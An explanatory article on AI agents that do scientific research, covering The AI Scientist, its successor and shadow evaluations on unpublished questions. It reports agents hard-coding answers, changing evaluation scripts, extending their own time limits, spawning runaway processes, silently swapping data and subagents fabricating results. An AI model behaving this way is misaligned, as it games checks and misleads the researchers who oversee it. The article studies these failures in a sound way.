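# Using AI agents for scientific research, including research on AI systems

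## What research agents are and how they could speed up science

Research agents are AI systems that carry out parts of scientific research. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the results and draft papers. Scientists use them in biology, chemistry, materials science, mathematics and computer science. Some researchers also use them to study other AI models, to explain how those models work or to make them safer.

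Every research agent is built around a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text, so it can describe an experiment but not run one. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a code runner, a web search or laboratory software. Raschka describes this process as a loop in *Components of A Coding Agent*. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the output as text, and the model reads it and writes the next command.

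The software around the model is called the scaffold. It supplies the tools, stores notes between steps, sets the instructions and sometimes starts several copies of the model to divide up a job. "Harness" is a common synonym, and UNU's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the two words as equivalent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the code that calls the model and determines when to stop, and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools the model works from, though it notes that people also use "scaffold" more broadly.

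Programs that do science are much older than language models. DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues began at Stanford in 1965, worked out possible structures of organic molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM started from elementary ideas about sets and arrived at concepts such as prime numbers, while Pat Langley's BACON searched tables of measurements for equations and rediscovered known laws, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion. Ross King's robot scientist Adam, which became widely known in 2009, also did the lab work. It formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for certain enzymes, ran growth experiments to test them and interpreted the results. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge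 (King is one of the co-authors). The paper also points out that such closed-loop systems search only the experiments and models that people have specified. A language model loosens that restriction because it can take a goal in plain English and write new code to pursue it.

### The research cycle

Authors cut up the research process in different ways, but most versions contain these steps:

1. Question: someone decides what is worth finding out.
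2. Literature: they read what others have already established.
3. Hypothesis: they propose an answer that an experiment could contradict.
4. Experimental design: they choose what to measure, what to compare it with and how much data to collect.
5. Execution: they run the code or do the bench work.
6. Analysis: they clean the data, do the statistics and decide what the results mean.
7. Write-up: they describe the work so that others can follow and repeat it.
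8. Review: other researchers look for mistakes.

Research projects rarely move through their stages in order, because a surprising result sends the team back to the hypothesis and a reviewer's objection can send it back to the design. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) lists nine research tasks, with ethics approval as a separate one, and classes only execution as physical. The other eight are mostly reading, thinking and writing, so language models can be used in nearly all of them.

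How many steps the agent takes over depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement loop, such as autoresearch, a script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | Proposes a change to some code, runs it, reads the score, repeats | Choose the question, the data and the scoring rule; write up and review |
| Hypothesis generator, such as Google's AI co-scientist | Reads literature, proposes and ranks hypotheses, often suggests a design | Choose the question; run the experiments and judge the outcome |
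| Laboratory agent, such as the chemistry system Coscientist | Plans a procedure, operates instruments through software, analyses the data | Choose the goal; stock the laboratory and do what its machines cannot |
| End-to-end system, such as The AI Scientist | Everything from the idea to the paper and an automated review | Choose the broad topic; decide which papers to submit |

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery*, sort a large number of such systems by research step and find that current ones work mostly on computers, using simulations instead of physical experiments. Hardware is part of the reason. Musslick and colleagues give three other reasons a step can be hard to automate: scattered or unreliable inputs, too many options to search, and a goal that is partly a matter of taste. Choosing the research question is hard for the first and third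 reasons, since it draws on colleagues' opinions, funding announcements and a sense of what matters. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to stay central to framing problems, critical judgment and accountability while agents do the large-scale exploration.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended research

A verifier is anything that scores a result without human judgment, such as a benchmark, a test suite or a program that checks mathematical proofs. A research task is verifiable if a verifier can score its success. Making a program run faster and proving a theorem already stated in formal language are both verifiable. Open-ended research also requires deciding what to test, what evidence would settle the question and when an approach has failed.

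Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, draw a similar distinction between "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, and "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They treat it as a spectrum and warn that work that looks crisp often involves judgment calls. For example, an agent that searches an AI model for harmful behaviour still has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Musslick and colleagues use Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin as their example of human judgment, and it also shows what a score can miss. Mould had contaminated one of Fleming's bacterial cultures, so a script that scored the dish on whether the planned culture had survived would have marked it as a failure.

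When a verifier exists, an agent can improve its results by hill-climbing, which means trying changes repeatedly and keeping those that improve its score. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a small case that shows how well this works and how it goes wrong. Their app checks whether users have memorised passages of the Quran, and it needed a program that could take an error-ridden speech-to-text transcript and work out which verses the person had recited. They had 258 recordings with correct answers attached. Their verifier was a script that compared a program's answers with the correct ones and returned an error score, which was 2.0 for an empty program and close to 0 for a perfect one. Two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did the hill-climbing. In each round, the agent changed the program, ran the script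 and kept the change only if the error fell. It continued for up to 30 rounds or one hour.

Over three runs each, Codex's programs had an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code's 0.078, so Codex was about ten times better on score alone. When the researchers read the code, they found that all six programs used much the same algorithm, but Codex's three also contained 19, 39 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One entry recognised a single garbled transcript and returned the answer for it. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score by a shortcut that defeats the score's purpose. A list of memorised answers is useless to the next person who recites into the app. The script made the shortcut easy by printing the correct verse numbers every time a program missed, and the instructions did not forbid copying them.

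To catch this sort of problem, researchers use a held-out test, which stays hidden from the researcher or agent and shows whether an improvement carries over to new cases. In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues let the agents work with 151 of the recordings and kept back 107. The agents' programs no longer contained memorised answers. It isn't clear which change did this, because the researchers also stopped printing correct answers, told both agents about the hidden recordings and isolated the runs from one another. The visible score was still misleading, as one Codex program had an error of 0.0075 on the recordings available to the agent and 0.087 on the hidden ones. The researchers had not predicted that Codex's programs would be somewhat better than Claude Code's at identifying and splitting hidden verses (an error of 0.085 against 0.121), although one of Codex's programs also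 mistook something else for a recitation. The first study's scores could not have shown that the agent that cheated was also capable of writing the better algorithm.

Agents often take such shortcuts when they are available. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted one in each of three small data-analysis tasks and gave the tasks to seven agents, most of them running on models that have since been replaced. In one task the labels were coin flips. No legitimate method can beat 50% accuracy there, so a consistently higher score means that the program has fitted those particular flips. Two AI judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate was lowest on the coin flips, at 16.3%, and highest, at 82.5%, on a task where the program could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Half the runs carried an explicit rule against such shortcuts, and the rate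 there was still 54.0%. It was 60.2% in the other half, which asked only for the best possible visible score, so an agent that took the shortcut there arguably did as it was told. The tasks were designed as bait, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary research.

A held-out test is also reliable only if it stays secret. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that an agent may be able to read the evaluation code or infer how the hidden score works, and then tailor its solution to what it learns. PostTrainBench is a benchmark in which agents train a raw language model to perform better. Its organisers had to re-audit their leaderboard because some agents had built training data around the hidden test items and others had submitted a model that someone else had already trained.

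### How much faster a whole project can go

If agents make one part of a project ten times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by much less. Let p be the share of the original time that agents can accelerate, and s the factor by which they accelerate it. The accelerated part now takes p/s of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

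speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose agents can do 60% of a project's work ten times faster, so p = 0.6 and s = 10. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, making it about 2.2 times faster. If agents did their share a hundred times faster, the project would be about 2.46 times faster. The limit is 1/0.4 = 2.5 because the other 40% of the work takes as long as before, so a ten-month project would still take at least four months.

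The formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings diminishing returns. Blekhman gives a pessimistic example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, where literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project, so doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

Part of the other 40% is usually the work people do with the agents, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides into telling the agent what is wanted, checking its output, correcting it and breaking the job into pieces. Another part is the time physical processes take, such as cells dividing or a three-month follow-up of patients. Much of the rest is institutional delay. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and one study in which peer review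 took 17 weeks even though reviewers spend only about six hours on a review in each round. Almost all of that time is waiting, which a faster agent can't shorten unless the institution changes too.

Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a hypothetical 36-month biomedical project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, including 3 months of biological waiting that cannot be shortened. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts the project to 19.5 months. Making only the cognitive work 100 times faster cuts it to 12.2 months, a threefold gain. If the rest of the physical work also goes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, including the 3 months of waiting. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the most favourable reports on particular tasks. Measured speed-ups for whole projects are much rarer, and seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers Hebenstreit and colleagues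 consulted thought the estimate for running experiments was too high.

Raising p to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 2.5 to 10, so giving agents one more slow step can matter more than making them faster at the steps they already do. Liang assumes that checking takes human time in proportion to how much the agent produces, except where formal proofs or automated tests can verify the work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accordingly suggests that formal and theoretical fields may speed up first. The formula describes one project of fixed size, so a laboratory that runs twenty projects side by side may get far more done without finishing any single one much sooner.

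### Why agents often study AI models

Experiments on AI models avoid many of these delays. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, chose machine learning for The AI Scientist, and note that experiments in the field usually take place entirely on a computer. Most need only a model and computing time, with no cells to grow and usually no patients to recruit. A researcher with access to a model's files can copy it, rerun it under identical conditions, alter one component and record every number inside it as it runs, which a biologist cannot do with a mouse. An agent can therefore handle execution, otherwise the one physical step in the cycle, by writing code.

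Karpathy's autoresearch shows how short the cycle can get. Its agent edited the training code of a small language model, trained the model for at most five minutes, and kept the edit if the model's error on test text fell. The agent found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

Not all AI research is this quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. Bowkis and colleagues see a further difficulty in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers working to make models more capable get fast feedback because benchmarks measure roughly what they want to improve. Alignment researchers can't safely test an advanced model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure proxies, such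 as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the advanced model.

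## The AI Scientist: writing machine-learning papers from idea to review

The AI Scientist starts from a subfield of machine learning and produces finished papers, each with a review. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced the first version in 2024 and a second in 2025. *Nature* published the full account, by Yamada and colleagues, in 2026. The system is a scaffold that passes work between commercial language models. In the newer version, OpenAI's o3 proposes the ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code. Both models are now more than a year and a half old, so the results below probably understate what the same scaffold could do with current models.

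### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist first prompts a model for research ideas, one at a time. The prompt describes the model as an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish, and includes the ideas it has already produced. The model gives each idea a title, an experimental plan and scores out of ten for interest, feasibility and novelty. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, for earlier work. It can search up to ten times, reading the abstracts of the top ten results each time, and it drops an idea if it finds a paper that overlaps too much.

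The next step depends on the mode. In the template-based mode, a person supplies working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The agent plans up to five experiments as changes to that code and runs them one after another. If a run crashes, a coding assistant called Aider receives the error message and tries up to four times to fix it. In the template-free mode, the agent starts from something like a paper's abstract and writes all the code itself, usually with public datasets.

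In both modes, the model keeps notes on its results and writes the paper from those notes and its plots, in the format of a machine-learning conference. It searches the literature again, for up to 20 rounds, and must justify each citation. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then grades the paper. Template-based papers cost about $10 to $15 each. A template-free paper takes a few hours to 15 hours.

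### The tree search

The template-based mode has an obvious weakness: if an early experiment goes badly, the later ones build on it anyway. The template-free mode keeps many versions of an experiment and can return to any of them. The versions form a tree, in which each node holds a script, the plan behind it, its results and plots, and a label of "buggy" or "non-buggy". The search works like this:

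1. A model writes a plan and a script, and ordinary software runs the script for up to an hour.
2. If the script crashes, the system labels the node buggy and stores the error message.
3. If the script finishes, the agent plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.
4. The system picks several nodes to develop in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy one to repair. Otherwise GPT-4o picks the most promising working node, going by its scores, the course of its training and the quality of its plots.
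5. Each chosen node gets a "child", which is a repaired or improved version of the script, and the cycle starts again.

The tree grows in four stages. The agent first gets a basic version running, then tunes settings such as the learning rate, then carries out the research plan. In the last stage it runs ablations, removing one component at a time to see whether it mattered. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the best node, and the next stage grows from there. Some nodes only repeat an experiment from different random starting points, so the paper can report an average and a spread. For the workshop test described below, the budget was 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others.

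### Testing the Automated Reviewer

The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In a sixth call, the model acts as area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the other reviews, and accepts or rejects the paper.

Yamada and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Conferences reject most submissions, so a program that rejected everything would have been correct on about 65% of the papers in their main sample. They therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the program accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing scores about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on 1,000 papers from 2017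 to 2024, though some of those papers and their decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in that data.

Human reviewers are not very consistent either. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. If the first committee's decisions count as correct, the second accepted 99 of the 206 papers it should have accepted (48%) and rejected 462 of the 558 it should have rejected (83%). That is a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as the program's. But the two make opposite mistakes:

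| | Good papers turned away | Weak papers let in |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |

"Good" and "weak" here mean only that the reference committee accepted or rejected the paper. For a system that can write a paper for $15, letting in half of the weak papers is a more worrying mistake than turning away good ones. The balance between the two errors is easy to shift. When the researchers added an instruction to reject papers if in doubt, the share of weak papers let in fell from 45% to 18% and the share of good papers turned away rose from 15% to 41%, while balanced accuracy hardly changed. They left the instruction out of the final version.

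The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with people is rough, because the two sets of papers come from different conferences. The accepted ICLR papers were also final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so some of what the program detected may have been polish.

Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to measure how paper quality changes with the model. They ran the system on 11 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models produced papers with higher scores. Scores also rose with more computing time, as the budget for the last two stages of the tree search grew from 4 nodes to 32. They tested each budget on only six papers from three ideas, so the overall trend is more reliable than the score at any one budget. By o4-mini's scores, the average paper from the most recent models came close to the borderline for a workshop.

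### Three papers at a workshop

The researchers then submitted the system's papers for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects failures and negative results in deep learning. The conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the test beforehand. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

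The AI Scientist generated 161 ideas for the workshop, and people picked three. It then made 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 write-ups. For each idea, people picked one attempt and one write-up, after checking that the code ran and matched the idea and that the citations and figures displayed properly. They did not edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues are right that the three papers would have existed without this filtering, at a higher total cost, but someone would still have had to find them among many others. With its usual conference prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three below the acceptance threshold. After the researchers recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it rated one above the threshold, the same paper that the human reviewers preferred.

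That paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, placing it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do with every AI-generated submission, because the field had no standards yet for publishing fully automated research. The other two papers were not good enough to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances rather than one.

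The successful paper reported a negative result. It tested a way to help an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, solve kinds of arithmetic expression it had not seen in training. The method penalised large differences between the vectors that represent successive symbols, but it brought no clear benefit and sometimes made results worse.

The researchers read the code and found that about 57% of the test items also appeared in the training data, so the test measured memory as well as generalisation. The paper credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors. It also described the penalty so unclearly that a reader could think it applied to the network's internal state instead of its inputs, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 summarised it that way. The researchers judged the paper borderline for a workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for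 the main conference.

### What acceptance shows

Another set of reviewers might well have decided differently. NeurIPS ran its two-committee experiment in 2014 and 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In the 2021 counts given above, the committees split on 203 of 764 papers, and the second accepted only 99 of the first one's 206 choices. Reviewers are also often not experts on the paper's subject, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line, so they can easily miss an overlap between training and test data that is visible only in the code.

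A noisy test is still useful if everyone reports all their attempts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can instead submit many cheap papers, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rejections. Suppose a developer submits ten weak papers, and each has the 17% chance of acceptance that the second NeurIPS committee gave to papers the first had rejected. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 85%. Sakana AI disclosed its two failures along with its success, so this objection applies much less to its result than to a bare announcement of an acceptance. (Kirgis and colleagues prefer to have a paper's original authors grade an agent's attempt at the same question.)

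Two other companies made similar announcements in 2025. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, which is much harder to get into than a workshop. Autoscience reported that papers by its system Carl had passed review at an ICLR workshop. It is hard to tell how much people contributed to either system's papers. According to Yamada and colleagues, who built the rival system, people steered Zochi's experiments and made its figures by hand, and they wrote the related-work sections of Carl's papers and edited other parts. Yamada and colleagues add that Carl's papers went to a track for very short papers and that reviewers on average recommended rejection. Kirgis and colleagues describe a smaller human role in Zochi's paper, in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and answering the reviewers.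 Neither system is openly available, so outsiders can't check these accounts by running them.

### Independent tests

The AI Scientist's code is public, and other researchers have run it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the template-based version a topic from their own field, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They supplied two starting ideas and the system added ten. It labelled all twelve as novel, but several were well known, including micro-batching, a way of splitting up training data. The database it searched already contained papers on one of the starting ideas, "e-fold cross-validation", under that name. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching, which retrieves abstracts but does not synthesize what is already known in a field.

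Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. Some of those that ran were worthless. In the e-fold experiment, the agent planned to test four values of a setting but used only the first, and it never reran the standard method for comparison. Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper cited five works, and only 5 of the 34 citations across all the papers were from 2020 or later. One paper presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use increased.

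The researchers compared the output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were nonetheless impressed that each paper took only about $6 and three and a half hours of human work. Their evaluation covered one topic, one dataset and one model, GPT-4o from May 2024, so its findings apply more to the first version than to the approach as a whole.

They also tried the built-in reviewer on ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine, and the conference had rejected the only one it accepted. This looks like the opposite of the leniency described earlier, probably because of the choice of model. When Yamada and colleagues ran their reviewer on GPT-4o instead of o4-mini, it rejected 88% of the accepted papers.

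In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for subtler problems in the second version and in a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes so that neither system could rely on remembered results. In one experiment they offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty without revealing how hard each one was. When the prompt gave no earlier results, The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly, and 18% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels. When the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, that share rose to 47%. Easy datasets have high scores, so the system may have favoured high scores rather than easy datasets as such, but either way the resulting paper looks better than it should.

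Neither system trained on the test data. Both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they made up, and did not always mention it in the paper. Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems decide which experiment to report. They took five finished experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. Both systems still tended to favour the experiments with high test scores. Choosing experiments this way defeats the purpose of a held-out test. A tree search makes it easy to run dozens of experiments, and if an agent reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck.

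Readers can rarely see these flaws in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them, and from the paper alone it was right 51% of the time, close to chance. With the code and the log of the agent's work, it was right 74% of the time. They recommend that journals and conferences require both.

### The edited time limit

Some of the system's shortcuts affected the computer it ran on as well as the paper. Yamada and colleagues report that when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run it wrote code that relaunched itself, so the number of running processes kept growing. In a third it saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled almost a terabyte of storage. In the language-modelling experiments, a common failure was to let the model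 see part of the text it was supposed to predict, so it scored very well despite being useless.

The agent had been told to make the experiment work, and a longer time limit is a simple fix for a timeout error, so it need not have wanted to escape control to act this way. The system had very little sandboxing (software barriers that confine a program to its own files and resources), so the agent could make changes its designers had not intended. This freedom was occasionally useful, as when the agent noticed and fixed a mistake in a template the researchers had written. The researchers now recommend strict sandboxing, with restricted internet access and limits on storage and processes.

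### The Agentic Scientist

In October 2026 Sakana AI described a successor in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026). It was meant to fix two weaknesses of earlier systems, which had poor checks on whether an experiment tested the intended idea and tended to do little more than hill-climbing. A project starts from a task specification, which contains a starting program, a script that scores changes to it and, optionally, a separate final test on different data. People can write the specification or have an agent draft it.

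Several agents then work in parallel, each in its own workspace. In each cycle, an ideation agent, which may read files but not run experiments, writes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric of conditions the work must meet. An execution agent then carries out the plan. Its program replaces the current best only if it runs correctly and scores higher. The agents share their conclusions after each cycle. Separating planning from execution leaves a record of what the agent set out to test before it saw the results. Other agents then run ablations on the winning program and write a paper in which each claim links to the data behind it. An auditing agent compares the text with the data and flags overstatements.

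The researchers used a development version of the system to write a paper on an old method for training neural networks, and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and the conference accepted it as a talk. People chose the topic and the benchmarks, removed citations that did not support the text and toned down claims, for example changing "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with". Before submission they added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7% of the draft.

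In the larger evaluation, which had no such help with the papers, Lange and colleagues prepared five tasks, including predicting future frames of the video game Pong and improving a tool for interpreting language models. They ran each task with 14 combinations of model and coding scaffold, producing 70 papers. Newer models tended to get higher review scores, and the model mattered more than the scaffold. Papers whose programs performed better on the task also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44 across all 70), though one task showed little connection. All the scores came from the AI reviewer, still running on o4-mini, and no humans graded the papers, so the results are better evidence that the system works with many different models than that its papers are good.

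In a separate study, the agents had to improve the code that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The score was the share of problems the trained model got right in a single attempt. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent also changed the scoring so that the trained model answered each problem several times and its most common answer counted. Majority voting usually raises accuracy, but it does not improve the training, as the task required. The same problem occurred in some runs in another part of the study, where the agents could not share what they had learned.

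Neither the scoring script nor the rubric flagged the change, and the researchers found it only when they checked the programs by hand. The instructions had called for a better training algorithm without saying that the evaluation must stay fixed, and the rubric didn't cover this either. Kimi K3 still improved faster and more consistently than the other agents when the programs with this change were excluded. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, followed the instructions so strictly that it never adjusted the training settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results.

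## Testing agents on unpublished research questions

Agents have beaten human experts at several research tasks with a fixed score, including one in alignment, but such tasks leave out the judgment needed for open-ended research. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and elsewhere tried another method. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and the paper's authors graded what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their paper. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the problem.

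### The two questions

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper is about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour in language models. The question was whether a researcher can break a persona down into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

The second is about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data, for example clinical or financial records. These models lose accuracy when new data differ from the examples they work from (distribution shift), and they give no warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data and use something particular to this kind of model.

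Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for renting GPUs (the processors that run AI experiments), a Linux machine and the open web. Each agent could hand work to subagents and check its remaining time and money at any moment. One subagent acted as a NeurIPS referee and saw only the finished PDF. Each agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The papers' authors worded the questions and helped set the budgets, but gave no hints about promising approaches.

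People intervened three times. They fixed an OpenClaw bug that crashed sessions. They extended the five-day deadline by a day because both agents had handed in drafts that their own referee rated a weak reject. They asked for a rewrite because the drafts were nearly unreadable.

### What the authors thought

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|
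| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected to its main claim, that no warning signal from inside the model could work. The agent had concluded this after trying a few such signals and finding that they failed. The alarm it recommended instead was close to published methods, and scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review because they ran onto a tenth page, one over the limit.

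The agents' engineering was much better. They ran hundreds of experiments without human help, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The personas run also produced one result that interested Africa. Training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

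Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents gave up marketable claims too readily. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. One agent did save an access token (in effect a password) in its code repository.

### Five failure modes

The researchers grouped the failures into five types. The first is poor judgment about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first method, dropped the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. It then built the paper on five hand-picked traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each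 trait. Because it had trained the model on text typical of each trait, a higher count may only mean that the model had learned the vocabulary.

The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The referee never accepted a draft in either run, and it recommended a weak reject in all ten of the tabular agent's rounds of review and revision. It named many of the faults that the human graders later found, including the hand-picked traits and a general claim based on a few failed signals. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but dull. Africa noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Both agents also overvalued the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both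 papers were bad, a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, so these runs don't show that the AI referee is a good judge of research.

Backtracking was a related problem. The tabular agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and could have started a subagent with no record of the failed attempts. Instead, it spent the time on a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. The task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

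The agents also underused their time and money. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper again. The personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget, and the tabular agent about 40%. The researchers suspect that agents learn how long work takes from human writing, and don't recognise that they can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

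The last failure mode is instruction drift, in which an agent follows its instructions less and less as a run goes on. Agents had explored too little in pilot runs, so the researchers required them to wait at least 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. They also broke the page limit, and one never used the paid review it had been given. The drift probably occurs because the scaffold condenses earlier text when a long run fills the model's context window, and instructions get lost.

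These categories overlap, and the collaborators disagree about whether the underlying problem is a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to stick with an early view.

Before the runs, twelve collaborators who knew the scaffold but not the questions made forecasts. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the authors would give a paper at least a weak accept, and individual estimates ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven expected weak creativity and judgment to be the main cause of any failure, and ten expected shortcuts such as underpowered experiments. Nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which proved too pessimistic about the engineering. Seven expected selective reporting, which the researchers did not find.

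### How far the result carries

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. This could bias them against the agent's answers, and Africa did remark in a review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Such bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the AI referee raised many of the same objections without having seen the graders' own papers. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It has released both reviews but withheld the detailed logs for the tabular paper, which was not yet public.

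The scaffold is a more serious concern. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the tabular run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time, which could itself make it forget instructions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this mattered little because both papers were similarly poor, but that compares only two runs. Better evidence comes from their repeat of the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, which also produced underpowered experiments, no new contribution and badly formatted figures. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset with a distribution shift, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

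Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and developers have since released stronger models than the two tested. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research. The team plans follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

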